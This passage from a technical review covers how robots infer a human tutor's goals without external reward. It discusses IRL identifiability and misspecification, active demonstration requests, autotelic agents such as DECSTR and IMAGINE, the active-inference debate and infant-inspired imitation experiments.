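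The results about the simple explanations are proofs, provided that the programming language can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. The claim that a realistic explanation is more complex is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Even if the conjecture were wrong, simplicity would not distinguish the tower-lover from the tower-hater.

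People nevertheless infer what others want all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how others plan, and cannot have learned these assumptions from observation. A robot would need such assumptions too.

### How accurate must the assumptions be?

A designer loses little by assuming that people mostly do what serves their goals. This excludes a tutor who fails at everything, but no household has such a tutor. Inverse planning already makes this assumption through the Boltzmann rule. Tutors who fit the rule only roughly are harder to handle. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far a person can depart from the learner's model before the learner draws the wrong conclusions, and their 2024 work extends the answer.

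A wrong β does no harm when the learner knows the teacher's policy completely, because the learner still recovers a multiple of the right reward function, which ranks policies in the same way. With only a few demonstrations, however, the error does matter, as the tests of QVIRL showed.

A learner that assumes the tutor's mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern can still succeed when they don't. Skalse and Abate proved that it finds the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the tutor chooses the best action most often. The learner can therefore tolerate occasional mistakes of any kind, but not habitual ones. For example, a tutor who usually starts with the smallest block because it lies on top of the pile would teach the robot that small blocks belong at the bottom. A learner that assumes the tutor is perfectly optimal has no such guarantee if the tutor departs from that assumption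 in any way.

Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are much more serious. Any such error, however small, can leave the learned reward function half the maximum distance from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. This is a practical problem because engineers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the tutor's observed action frequencies can lead to large errors in the reward. They worry less about that result because the proof relies on tutors who are nearly indifferent to outcomes.

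People may not have a discount factor in the usual sense at all. Psychological research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising costs 16 at the next step and brings benefits worth 30 at the step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth

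−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

to someone who has not joined yet, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she goes home. A learner that assumed ordinary discounting might conclude that she likes owning a membership for its own sake.

Every form of discounting except exponential can produce such reversals. Skalse and Abate proved that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the optimal policy. Part of the difficulty is that "optimal" becomes ambiguous, since the same person wants one thing when buying the membership and another when going home. This may hardly matter for a tower that takes a minute to build, but it could matter more for chores whose benefits come later, such as putting the blocks away so that nobody steps on them in the morning.

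### Better evidence

A robot can reduce some of the ambiguity by watching its tutor in several environments. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing this in 2021. For instance, a tutor who liked blocks to slip would choose polished blocks over rough ones when she had both. But a tutor who hated towers and always picked the worst action for preventing them would choose the rough blocks, just as a tutor who loved towers would. These last two tutors would act alike in every environment, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

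The robot can also choose which demonstrations to request. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), it picks a situation and the expert shows what to do from there. The robot chooses the situation that it expects to reveal most about where its own policy falls short. It aims for a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, loses no more than ε compared with the best one. The expected number of requests before it gets there is at most

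4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / ( δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² )

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and h measures the robot's initial uncertainty. This is the first guarantee of its kind for experts who make mistakes.

The bound is extremely loose. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it exceeds a trillion requests. In simulations on random grids of that size, a version of the method that concentrates on the squares the robot is likely to visit met the same standard within 50 requests. The proof is reassuring mainly because some ways of choosing demonstrations never succeed. An earlier method asks about situations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One test grid contained a jail with no way out. All actions were equally good there, so the expert's choices stayed unpredictable, and the earlier method kept asking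 about the jail and learned nothing useful. The method of Bajgar and colleagues found an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 versions of this grid.

However, the 1 − δ in the guarantee is the robot's own degree of belief, calculated on the assumption that the expert follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β in an environment with known dynamics. If the expert breaks these assumptions, the robot could meet the standard by its own calculation and still have the wrong goal. The tests could not reveal this because their simulated experts followed the rule.

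### Better theories of how people plan

A designer can also give the robot a more realistic model of how people plan. People look only a limited distance ahead, and this can make their behaviour more revealing. Someone who considered only the next step would keep the tower if she had the builder's reward, because she would get 1 instead of 0, and knock it down if she had the toppler's, because she would get 10 instead of 2. The robot can use this difference only if it knows, or can infer, how far ahead she looks.

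In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer both the reward and how far ahead a person plans. Their method trains several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. A further network sets the mix of policies for each situation, since a person may plan less carefully in front of an oncoming car than on an empty road.

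The data came from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the percentage of their actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, with unlimited foresight | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
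| Copying actions, with no reward function | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Letting foresight vary within an episode clearly helped to predict what people did, but it is less clear that it helped to infer what they wanted. The rewards inferred by the new method had a correlation of about 0.75 with those from the standard method in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of a single method agreed only slightly better in the crossing task and about equally well on the highway, so the new planner apparently changed the inferred rewards little. The study also had no record of the participants' true rewards to compare them with. Predictive accuracy is a poor substitute, because plain copying predicted best without inferring any goal, and Milli and Dragan's example had already shown that a better predictor can be worse at recovering goals.

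Kim and colleagues also had to make an assumption to resolve the shaping ambiguity. When a policy adds up rewards over only a few steps, the Φ terms no longer cancel, leaving a value for the state reached after those steps. The team therefore set Φ to zero everywhere. This makes the shared reward consistent across policies but does not show that it is the participants' own.

### Learning people's biases from known rewards

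A designer could have the robot learn people's biases instead of specifying them. But if the robot learns the biases and the reward together from the same behaviour, it again can't rule out that someone who builds towers hates them and always fails to get what they want. In 2019, Shah and colleagues examined learning the two in separate steps. The robot first watches people do tasks whose reward it knows, such as a game played for points, and learns how their choices differ from the best ones. It then uses what it learned to infer what they want in a new task.

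Known rewards let the robot choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. If it knows that a tutor wants a tower and sees her build one, it can rule out that she always picks the worst action. However, according to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that this approach "comes with significant practical challenges". It also assumes that people have the same biases in the new task as in the game.

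The more serious drawback for teaching without a reward is that somebody has to tell the robot what people wanted in the earlier tasks. These known rewards never score the robot's own actions, but they are outside information about success, and the robot uses them to build its theory of its tutor. A robot that later learned a new task purely from demonstrations would still not have learned without a reward in the strong sense, because its earlier training included known rewards.

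A learned hierarchical prior does not avoid this problem. The robot that learned how often a family builds towers had to use a planner to interpret each earlier project. If the planner makes the same error every time, the prior accumulates it. Suppose everyone in the family wants six-block towers but tends to lose patience after four. After ten projects, a robot that does not model impatience will strongly expect four-block towers. When a more patient child adds a fifth block, the robot will probably treat it as a slip. Observing other impatient families would make the robot more confident in this mistake.

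A hierarchical model can still learn which goals are common and how tutors differ within a range the designer has described, such as different values of β or different teaching styles. But it cannot learn from behaviour alone that people tend to pursue their goals, because the opposite assumption would fit the same behaviour at every level. The strong version can allow a designer to supply this as a general assumption about people, because it does not score any task. More detailed assumptions about biases are harder to supply, since somebody has to find out what the biases are.

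### Different bodies and viewpoints

Even with an accurate theory of planning, a robot misreads the tutor's intentions if it applies the theory to its own situation instead of hers. Roboticists call the task of relating one body's actions to another's the correspondence problem. A robot that copies has to find an arm movement that matches the movement of a human hand. A robot that infers goals can skip this step, but it still has to work out which actions would have been sensible for the tutor, given her body.

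Suppose the teacher picks up the blue block, and the robot must infer whether she wants that block in particular or would be happy with either. The red and blue blocks are equally close to her, so with no preference she would take the blue one half the time. The robot's own arm, however, would need two extra steps to reach the blue block. If the robot models her reach as its own, with β = 2, it calculates that someone with no preference would take the blue block only about 2% of the time. Starting from even odds, it then assigns a 98% probability to her wanting the blue one. With a correct model of her reach, that probability would be 67%.

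Verma and Rao's learner put itself in its teacher's place in this way, which worked because both moved through the maze by the same rules. A person and a robot arm move differently, so a robot arm that did the same would make the kind of error about dynamics for which Skalse and Abate found no safe limit.

Differences in viewpoint cause similar errors. A block may be hidden from the tutor behind the tower but in plain view of the robot's camera. If she never uses it, the robot may conclude that she doesn't want it in the tower, when in fact she doesn't know it is there. In 2020, Freedman and colleagues studied learners that are wrong about which options a person had and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that this mistake can be catastrophic.

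The difference between the tutor's body and the robot's also matters when the robot acts, because a reward function that suits the tutor's steady hands may favour the wrong actions for a shaky gripper. Defining the goal as the final arrangement of the blocks reduces this risk, since a standing tower is the same whoever built it. But this goal leaves out anything the tutor cares about during the building, such as not scratching the table.

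The robot can learn something about the teacher's body from the results of her actions. If a block slides off the tower, the slide doesn't reveal her goal, as Shon and colleagues explained, but it does show how steady her hands are. A robot could use such results to model the effects of her actions separately from the effects of its own. It would then plan with the model of her actions to infer what she wants, and with the model of its own actions to decide how to achieve it.

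## Once the goal is inferred, how does the learner acquire the skill?

A robot that is certain its tutor wants a tower may still drop the blocks it picks up. It can acquire the skill by planning with a model of its own actions, by imitating the tutor's movements, or by practising and scoring its own attempts.

| Route | What the robot needs | Does a reward remain inside the robot? |
|---|---|---|
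| Planning | An accurate model of what its own actions do, and a way to recognise the goal | Yes, a score for each imagined outcome |
| Imitation | The tutor's actions, in a form its own body can carry out | Not in plain copying |
| Self-scored practice | A way to recognise success from its own sensors, and many attempts | Yes, the inferred reward |

### From knowing to doing

To plan, the robot uses its model to predict where different sequences of actions lead, then carries out the one with the highest score. The score can be 1 for a tower and 0 for anything else, minus a small penalty per step. The robot needs no reward to learn the model, because even a clumsy movement shows what that movement does. But the model has to be accurate, because a planner will choose a precarious placement if its model wrongly predicts that the block will stay. Accuracy is harder to achieve with a gripper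 and wooden blocks, where the result depends on friction and the exact angle of the fingers, than in Verma and Rao's seven-by-seven maze, where the learner only had to know what each move did. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with their length. With four possible moves, there are more than a billion sequences of 15 steps.

Imitation needs no reward, but the robot still faces all the problems of having a different body and viewpoint from the tutor, even if it knows the goal. Small errors also add up. A robot that departs from the demonstration on 1% of its steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and may then face a situation the tutor never showed. Knowing the goal lets the robot separate demonstrations of towers from those of rows and notice when its attempt has failed, but it still has to learn how to recover. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' learner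 did badly when it trained only on demonstrations.

Learning by practice requires neither a perfect model nor a matching body. The robot tries something, compares the result with the inferred goal, and uses that comparison as the reward in an ordinary learning algorithm. The main difficulty is that a beginner almost never builds a tower, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and the robot learns nothing from it. A common remedy is hindsight experience replay. If the robot aimed for a tower and ended up with a row, it stores the attempt a second time as though the row had been the goal. The same movements now score 1, so the robot learns something about making rows. This works only if the robot's policy takes the goal as an input, so that it can learn about many goals at once.

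### Acting on a best guess

Planning and practice both search for the behaviour that scores highest under the inferred reward, so they are sensitive to mistakes in it. A robot that optimises only the most probable reward function will behave as if the alternatives were impossible. It may also end up in situations the demonstrations never covered, where the inferred reward has the least evidence behind it, much as the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* ended up in the lava.

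Suppose a glass stands beside the blocks. From the tutor's behaviour, the robot infers a probability of 0.6 that she doesn't mind if the glass is knocked over and 0.4 that she does. Reaching over the glass is the quickest way to build the tower, but it will knock the glass over. Going around takes longer. The robot can also watch her for another minute. Suppose this carries a penalty of 1 and would show whether she minds.

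| What the robot does | Value if she doesn't mind | Value if she minds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches over the glass | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Goes around | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Watches first, then chooses | 9 | 7 | 8.2 |

If the robot acts only on its best guess about whether she minds, it reaches over the glass, because that has a value of 10 and going around has a value of 8. If it averages over the posterior, it goes around. Reaching over would be justified only if the probability that she minds were below about 7%.

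Ramachandran and Amir showed that a learner can plan for the average reward. This gives the right choice between the first two rows, but it assumes that the robot will learn nothing more about the tutor. A robot that averages the rewards in advance calculates that watching would lose it one point and leave its average unchanged. Only a robot that keeps the whole posterior, and expects to update it, can work out that watching is worth the minute.

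Another shortcut is to find the best policy for each possible reward and then average the Q-values. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) used a learner of this kind as a baseline. The baseline sampled 50 versions of its environment and rewards, solved each one and averaged the results. It did well in a small test, but each Q-value assumes that the learner will act correctly from the next step on, as if it already knew which version was true. In the glass example, watching would therefore be worth 8.2 even if the tutor had left the room. The robot would learn nothing, make the same calculation again and wait forever.

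Keeping the posterior doesn't help if the designer's list of reward functions never mentions glasses, because every one of them then recommends reaching over.

### Practising before anyone asks

A tutor will not want to wait while her robot learns to grasp. The robot could practise many possible goals beforehand, so that when it infers what she wants, it already has the skill. Sigaud and colleagues call agents "autotelic" if they set their own goals and learn to achieve them from signals they generate themselves.

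*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes DECSTR, an agent that controls a simulated robot arm with three blocks. Its designers built in two concepts, "close" and "above", which infants also show early in development. Applying these concepts to every pair of blocks gives the nine yes-or-no facts that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues later used. There are 35 physically possible arrangements, and at first DECSTR knows none of them. Whenever an attempt ends in a new arrangement, DECSTR adds it to its list of goals. It rewards itself when the blocks match the goal it has chosen.

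DECSTR groups its goals by when it discovered them and chooses group i with probability

P(i) ∝ (1 − Cᵢ) × |LPᵢ|

where C is its recent success rate and LP, its learning progress, is the change in that rate. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time on easy goals and has improved by 0.02, 50% on medium goals with an improvement of 0.2, and 2% on hard goals with an improvement of 0.01. It will then choose medium goals about 90% of the time, hard ones 9% and easy ones 1%. Using the absolute value also sends it back to goals it has begun to forget.

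DECSTR mastered all 35 arrangements. A simulated partner helped by sometimes starting an attempt with blocks already stacked or with one in the gripper. Without this help, DECSTR learned significantly less well. It took about 1.2 million attempts to reach a 95% success rate. At a minute per attempt, a real robot would have to run continuously for more than two years.

DECSTR learned to follow instructions after it had learned its skills. The partner described 5,000 of its attempts in simple sentences, such as "get red above green", and a neural network learned to turn a sentence into arrangements that would satisfy it. DECSTR then followed 89% of instructions at the first attempt. This rose to 99% within five attempts, because after a failure it could choose another arrangement that fitted the same sentence. A comparison agent that learned its skills directly from the instructions followed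 76% and never learned to stack. Akakzia and colleagues used sentences to specify goals, but a goal inferred from a tutor's movements could be used in the same way, since DECSTR needs only an arrangement to aim for.

DECSTR's designers wrote its test for success, although nobody scored its attempts. The test calculates "above" and "close" from exact block positions, which are available in a simulator but not in a living room. Akakzia and colleagues argue, reasonably, that choosing a few such concepts requires less knowledge of the task than writing a reward for every goal. But it still requires some, and DECSTR cannot represent the goal of a tutor who cares about the order of the colours in a row of widely spaced blocks.

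### Learning to recognise success

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an agent that has to learn its own test for whether it has achieved a goal. It acts in a flat simulated world with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. It can move around, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. After each attempt, a program acting as a caretaker lists what the agent has achieved, in phrases such as "grasp red cat".

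IMAGINE stores each of the caretaker's phrases as a possible goal and pairs it with the final scene as an example of success. It pairs any stored goal the caretaker did not mention with the same scene as an example of failure. A neural network trained on these pairs predicts whether a scene satisfies a phrase, and its output, 1 or 0, is the agent's reward.

With this judge, the agent can practise goals that the caretaker has never described. It invents them by swapping words that appear in similar phrases. If it knows "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree", it can try "grow green tree". Fewer than half of the invented goals are achievable, and the agent sometimes attempts impossible ones, such as feeding furniture. Even so, inventing goals raised its success rate from 51% to 76% on achievable goals that the caretaker had never described.

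The agent learned to grow plants in this way. The caretaker had described growing animals, which can grow with either food or water, but never growing plants, which need water. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often. Its learned judge rewarded it only for bringing water, so it gradually began bringing water more often.

The caretaker need not stay throughout. An agent that invented goals and had a caretaker for only the first 10% of attempts did better on the undescribed goals than one that had a caretaker throughout but invented none. This is encouraging for household use, where a tutor might describe what the robot is doing for a while and then leave it to practise.

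The caretaker in IMAGINE describes outcomes without praising them or saying which one it would like, but the agent can still learn from the descriptions whether it succeeded. If it tries to grasp the red cat and then receives the phrase "grasp red cat", it knows that it succeeded. If the caretaker says nothing about the cat, the agent can infer that it failed, because the caretaker normally describes everything relevant. IMAGINE therefore learns without external reward only in a weak sense, since the caretaker still provides the information about success that a reward would.

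### What these agents lack as pupils

A robot can have many skills and still be hard to teach. Sigaud and colleagues compared such agents with a checklist drawn from research on how children learn. According to them, neither IMAGINE nor DECSTR can recognise when someone is teaching it, learn by watching others, build a model of its tutor, or internalise the tutor's guidance. Neither draws pragmatic conclusions from how a tutor chooses demonstrations. In the 1976 study of children building a pyramid, much of what the tutor said served to keep them working towards it. By contrast, the partners of IMAGINE and DECSTR never tried to keep the agent on one particular goal while it learned its skills.

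GANGSTR, a successor to DECSTR, trains with a tutoring procedure called "Help Me Explore". Sigaud and colleagues say this combination has a model of the tutor, can internalise guidance and can build skills out of simpler ones. It still does not learn by observation or recognise teaching. They also ask what a self-rewarding learner should do when its own evaluation is positive and the tutor's is negative.

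Researchers have since worked on several of the missing parts. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues developed a pragmatic learner, *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) examines how people understand a learning robot, and *GIFT* (2026) addresses inferring intent from demonstrations. The learned evaluators that Liang and colleagues compared in 2026 judge attempts from camera images instead of the exact object positions that IMAGINE and DECSTR use. None of these projects combined the parts in one agent that first practises its own goals, then infers a tutor's goal from her behaviour alone and adopts it.

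### Can beliefs do the work of a reward?

All the agents that plan or practise in these ways have an internal reward. Supporters of active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, dispute that agents need one. They propose that an agent uses a model to predict what it will sense, then acts to make those predictions come true. Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability. The agent usually cannot calculate surprise directly, so it minimises an upper bound on it called free energy. An agent that expects to see a tower will be surprised by a heap, and can reduce the surprise by building the tower.

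Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tested the idea on a standard problem in which a car must park near the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to take it straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The researchers expressed the goal as a probability distribution centred on the car being at rest in the parking place. They then designed an artificial landscape whose forces carried the car there by themselves.

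The agent spent 16 trials in this landscape with its own actions switched off. Random pushes moved the car away, the forces brought it back, and the agent learned to predict the motion. The researchers then returned the agent to the ordinary hill and switched its actions on. The motion it expected no longer happened by itself, so the agent used the engine to produce it, backing up the opposite slope and then climbing to the parking place. It did so even against an unexpected force like a strong wind. Friston and colleagues conclude that "we do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility".

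The agent never received a score. Its training resembles a lesson in which a tutor guides a robot's arm through a movement until the robot expects to move that way. But the researchers chose the parking place and shaped the landscape around it, and they acknowledge that the landscape encodes "an implicit cost-function". The agent also knew the correct form of the equations of motion and only had to learn their parameters. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes a later version of the problem in which the researchers give the agent an explicit cost function.

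### The same information in another form

Critics of the claim point out that a preferred distribution contains the same information as a reward. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write the conversion as

u(o) = ln p\*(o)

where p\*(o) is the probability the agent's preferences give to outcome o, and u(o) is its utility. If a robot prefers towers with probability 0.9 and heaps with probability 0.1, the utilities are −0.11 and −2.30. Adding 2.30 to both changes no decision and gives a reward of 2.2 for a tower and 0 for a heap. Sweeney and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, describe the preferences as "fixed, exogenous", so in their account they come from outside the agent's reasoning, as a designer's reward would.

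Inference alone would only give an agent predictions of what is likely to happen, so somebody has to add information about what is good. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about two methods that treat choosing actions as inference. Control as inference adds a variable meaning "this step was optimal", makes its probability depend on the reward, and infers which actions are likely if every step was optimal. Active inference puts the goal into the agent's expectations about what it will observe.

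Supporters partly concede this. Sajid and colleagues write that one could read a reward as the logarithm of a preference, or the reverse. But they reply that the two kinds of agent pursue different aims. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent tries to make outcomes occur in their preferred proportions. It also values information for its own sake. It chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy,

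G(a) = −E[ ln p\*(o) ] − expected information gain

where the information gain measures how much the outcome should reduce the agent's uncertainty.

This difference can lead the robot to act in a way its tutor would not want. Suppose a careful grip always produces a tower, a careless one does so 90% of the time, and the robot can see the result perfectly. With the preferences above, G is 0.11 for the careful grip and 0 for the careless one, so the robot chooses the careless grip, which matches the preferred proportions exactly. If the designer raises the preference for towers to 0.999, the values become 0.001 and 0.37, and the robot chooses the careful grip. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) identifies conditions under which the theory produces reward-maximising actions. The standard version can do so only when planning a single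 step ahead, while a newer, recursive version can do so over any finite number of steps.

Supporters also say that preferences belong to the agent, whereas a reward comes from its environment. That contrast is fair for textbook reinforcement learning, but a robot that infers a reward already computes it internally. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* also argues that value functions are circular explanations of behaviour, since theorists define the best behaviour by its value and value by the best behaviour. This may be a problem for someone explaining why animals want what they want, but it matters less to an engineer, who has to get the tutor's wishes into the robot either way.

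Sajid and colleagues' simulations show how much an active inference agent depends on its preferences. Their agents crossed a frozen lake of nine squares, scoring 100 for reaching a frisbee and nothing for falling into a hole. The active inference agent began with a model of the lake and a strong preference for the positive score.

| Agent | Average score, fixed goal |
|---|---|
| Active inference with preferences | 99.9 |
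| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 |
| Q-learning, constant exploration | 97.8 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 |

Without preferences, the agent still explored, which a learner driven only by reward would have no reason to do. But it fell into the hole as often as it found the frisbee, because it learned equally much from both. Curiosity could help a robot discover how blocks behave, but it would not make the robot build the tower its tutor wants.

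An active inference agent can also learn preferences from its own experience, by coming to prefer the outcomes it usually reaches. Sajid and colleagues note that it may then settle into behaviour that earns the lowest reward. For example, a robot that learns this way and keeps dropping blocks might come to prefer them on the floor.

The dispute continues, though the claim is now often more modest. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) says that active inference needs no "explicit reward function", because the agent's model encodes the rewarding states. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) follows Millidge and colleagues in saying that active inference differs from control as inference mainly in how reward enters the model.

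When a robot learns from a human tutor, where its preferences come from matters more than whether they take the form of a belief or a reward. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) estimates preferences from an expert's demonstrations and derives a reward directly from them. A robot that did this with a human tutor could learn from her behaviour alone. If its designers wrote the preferences instead, the robot would not have learned from her what she wanted.

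## What have robots learned from inferred intentions?

Several robots have inferred what a person wanted and acted on it without an external reward. Most of the tasks were small, though, and designers usually supplied the basic movements, the possible goals or both. Assessing these results therefore requires separating what each robot learned from what it started with.

### Four stages of imitation

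Much of this work is modelled on how infants develop. In *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007) proposed that robots could learn to imitate in the same order of stages that infants seem to follow.

| Stage | What infants do | What a robot would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Body babbling | Move their limbs and faces at random | What its own movements do |
| Imitating body movements | Stick out their tongues after an adult does | Which movement produces a posture it has seen |
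| Imitating actions on objects | Touch a panel with the forehead after an adult does | How objects respond to actions |
| Inferring intentions | Finish something an adult tried and failed to do | How people act when they have goals |

In the panel experiment, the panel lit up when touched. The infants watched a demonstration but had no chance to try it themselves. A week later, 67% of them touched the panel with their foreheads, while none of the infants who had not seen the demonstration did.

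The evidence for the fourth stage includes a version of the dumbbell experiment in which the toy was too big for the infants' hands. Some held one end between their knees and pulled the other with both hands, so they had adopted the adult's goal and found their own way to reach it. When a mechanical device made the same failed movements as the adult, infants were no more likely than usual to pull the toy apart, but they did pull it apart after seeing the device succeed. They seem to have looked for an intention behind a failure only when a person failed.

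Rao and colleagues express the stages in probabilities. Babbling gives the learner a forward model, P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The learner also estimates how often people take each action when they have goal g. Bayes' rule combines the two into a choice of action:

P(a | s, s′, g) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s, g)

Here s′ is the next state in a demonstration that the learner remembers. The learner works through the tutor's states one at a time, so it doesn't need a reward to identify valuable states.

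Rao and colleagues' worked example is another simulated maze, with 400 squares and three possible goals. The learner discovered the effects of its moves by wandering. After seeing two paths to one of the goals, it reached that goal too, but in more steps than the teacher. In a separate test, it correctly inferred the goal of an 85-step path at every plotted point except the first. That result is weaker than it looks, because the learner started with a higher prior for the correct goal, and most points averaged eight steps, which hid the ambiguous squares. Nobody scored the learner or confirmed its guesses, but its training paths were already sorted by goal. Rao and colleagues were still testing the approach on a robotic head and a small humanoid, and they acknowledge that the maze does not explain how infants interpret failed attempts.

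### Working out where someone is looking

*A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Chung, Friesen and colleagues, 2015) extends this work with a simulation of gaze following and an experiment with a robot arm. In the simulation, the goal is the place someone wants to look at.

The learner practises turning its head and learns two functions. One predicts where a movement will leave the head, and the other gives the movement that brings a chosen place into view. It learns both with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates a distribution over possible functions and can work with few examples. When a mentor's head turns, the learner estimates what it would be looking at if it were in the mentor's position. It converts that place into its own coordinates and turns to face it. The researchers supplied the conversion, so the learner did not have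 to solve that part of the problem of differing viewpoints itself.

The learner trained on 200 noisy examples. Its training included information about success, because the procedure was equivalent to discarding every movement that missed its target. But as with Verma and Rao's maze learner, these were practice targets, unrelated to what the mentor wanted. The learner used five observations of the mentor's final head position, because one was not enough to overcome its prior belief about where people look. In 375 test cases, it predicted its own gaze most accurately and followed the mentor's least accurately, since following requires both inferences and their errors add up.

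Chung and colleagues then recreated an experiment on infants and blindfolds. At 12 months, infants follow the head turn of an adult who is wearing a blindfold, as if the adult could see. After trying on an opaque blindfold, most stop, while infants who try one with a window continue. The researchers simulated 60 learners and gave a third of them experience with an opaque blindfold. Those learners found that no head movement brings anything into view when the blindfold is on, applied this to the mentor, and concluded that the mentor's head turn revealed no goal. The results matched the pattern in the infants.

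The simulation shows that experience of one's own body could explain the infants' behaviour. It does not show that infants reason this way, because the researchers gave the model a variable for blindfolds and the assumption that the mentor is like the learner. The idea is still useful for a household robot. If the robot has found that a tower blocks its own camera, it could infer that a tutor sitting behind the tower can't see the block on the other side.

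### Reaching the goal another way

The second experiment used a real arm and gripper with a toy pear, a toy lemon and a miniature roast chicken. A depth camera pointed down at the table, and software reduced each image to the toy's location (on the left, on the right or off the table). The robot's six built-in actions were placing or pushing a toy to each of these locations.

The robot tried every action ten times with each toy from each starting position and counted where the toy ended up. It then calculated the best action for each goal from these counts, without practising the goals. When a person moved a toy, the robot considered only the toy's location before and after, x and x′. It inferred the goal by adding up the actions that could have produced the change:

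P(g | x, x′) ∝ P(g) × Σₐ P(x′ | x, a) × P(a | g, x)

The robot inferred the right goal for all 12 changes of location that the researchers tested. But this was an easy test. The toy always ended up where the person wanted it, so a robot that assumed the goal was wherever the toy stopped would also have scored 12 out of 12.

Inferring the person's goal helped the robot choose how to act. The table gives the estimated percentage of successful moves for a robot that copies the person's type of movement and for one that picks its own action to reach the inferred goal.

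| Toy | Copies a placing movement | Copies a push | Chooses its own action | Chooses its own action and can ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 22.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 after placing, 72.5 after a push |
| Lemon | 52.5 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Chicken | 65 | 72.5 | 80 | 80 |

The clearest example is a pear that the robot was bad at picking up. Copying a person who lifted the pear usually failed, but a robot that had inferred where it should go could push it there instead.

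Chung and colleagues calculated these percentages from the probabilities the robot had learned rather than by counting successes in new trials. The robot also used the same few practice trials to choose its actions, so an action that happened to go well in practice would look better than it was. The advantage over copying is plausible, but the figures are probably too favourable.

The robot asked for help when its best action had less than a 50% chance of working, as when it had to move the pear from right to left. It had already settled on the goal, so it was asking the person to carry out a move rather than to confirm the goal. In a home, a request for help could easily also serve as a request for confirmation, since a person who heard the robot ask for the wrong move would probably say so.

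The robot received no external reward, evaluative feedback or confirmation while it learned to move the toys. The experiment therefore meets the strong version of learning without a reward, though in a very small setting with only three possible goals. The robot learned how each toy responds to its actions and used that to serve a person's goal, but it did not learn to grasp or push.

### Following a tutor's gaze to a task

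Chung and colleagues' simulated learner only followed its mentor's gaze. Sigaud and colleagues discuss an agent that a tutor can steer with her gaze and that also acts on what it sees. Pierre Fournier and colleagues introduced this agent in 2017 in *Combining artificial curiosity and tutor guidance for environment exploration*.

One group of researchers built two drives into a learning agent, one to follow the tutor's gaze and one to seek out novelty. A user sets the weight of each drive, and reward shaping adds both to the agent's reward as extra terms. In a pick-and-place task divided into discrete steps, a well-chosen combination led the agent to discover the task faster and more consistently than either drive alone. The researchers also tested the agent in a version of the environment with no reward and described the combination as promising for exploration in real life.

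The gaze drive is an internal reward that the designers wrote. It directs the agent's attention to certain objects but doesn't specify what to do with them. If the tutor looks at the red block and then the blue one, the agent may pick up the red block and move to the blue one, but the drive would reward a tower and a row equally. In the main experiment, the environment's reward could determine which to build, but in the reward-free version the tutor would have to keep guiding the agent. Someone must also compare how well agents perform with different combinations of weights to find the right ones, which is a mild form of selecting learners by their success.

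*CLIC* (Fournier, Colas and colleagues, 2019) describes a later agent that learns without any reward from its environment. It watches another agent that is not trying to teach, and uses its own current abilities to decide which of the other agent's goals to imitate. According to Sigaud and colleagues, its imitation still has the usual limits of copying demonstrations.

### Writing the intention as a program

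The robots described so far chose from a handful of goals, but a pretrained model that handles images and text can suggest far more. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use such a model to write the teacher's intention as a short Python program. The program takes a description of a scene and returns what the robot should achieve there, in what order and under which constraints.

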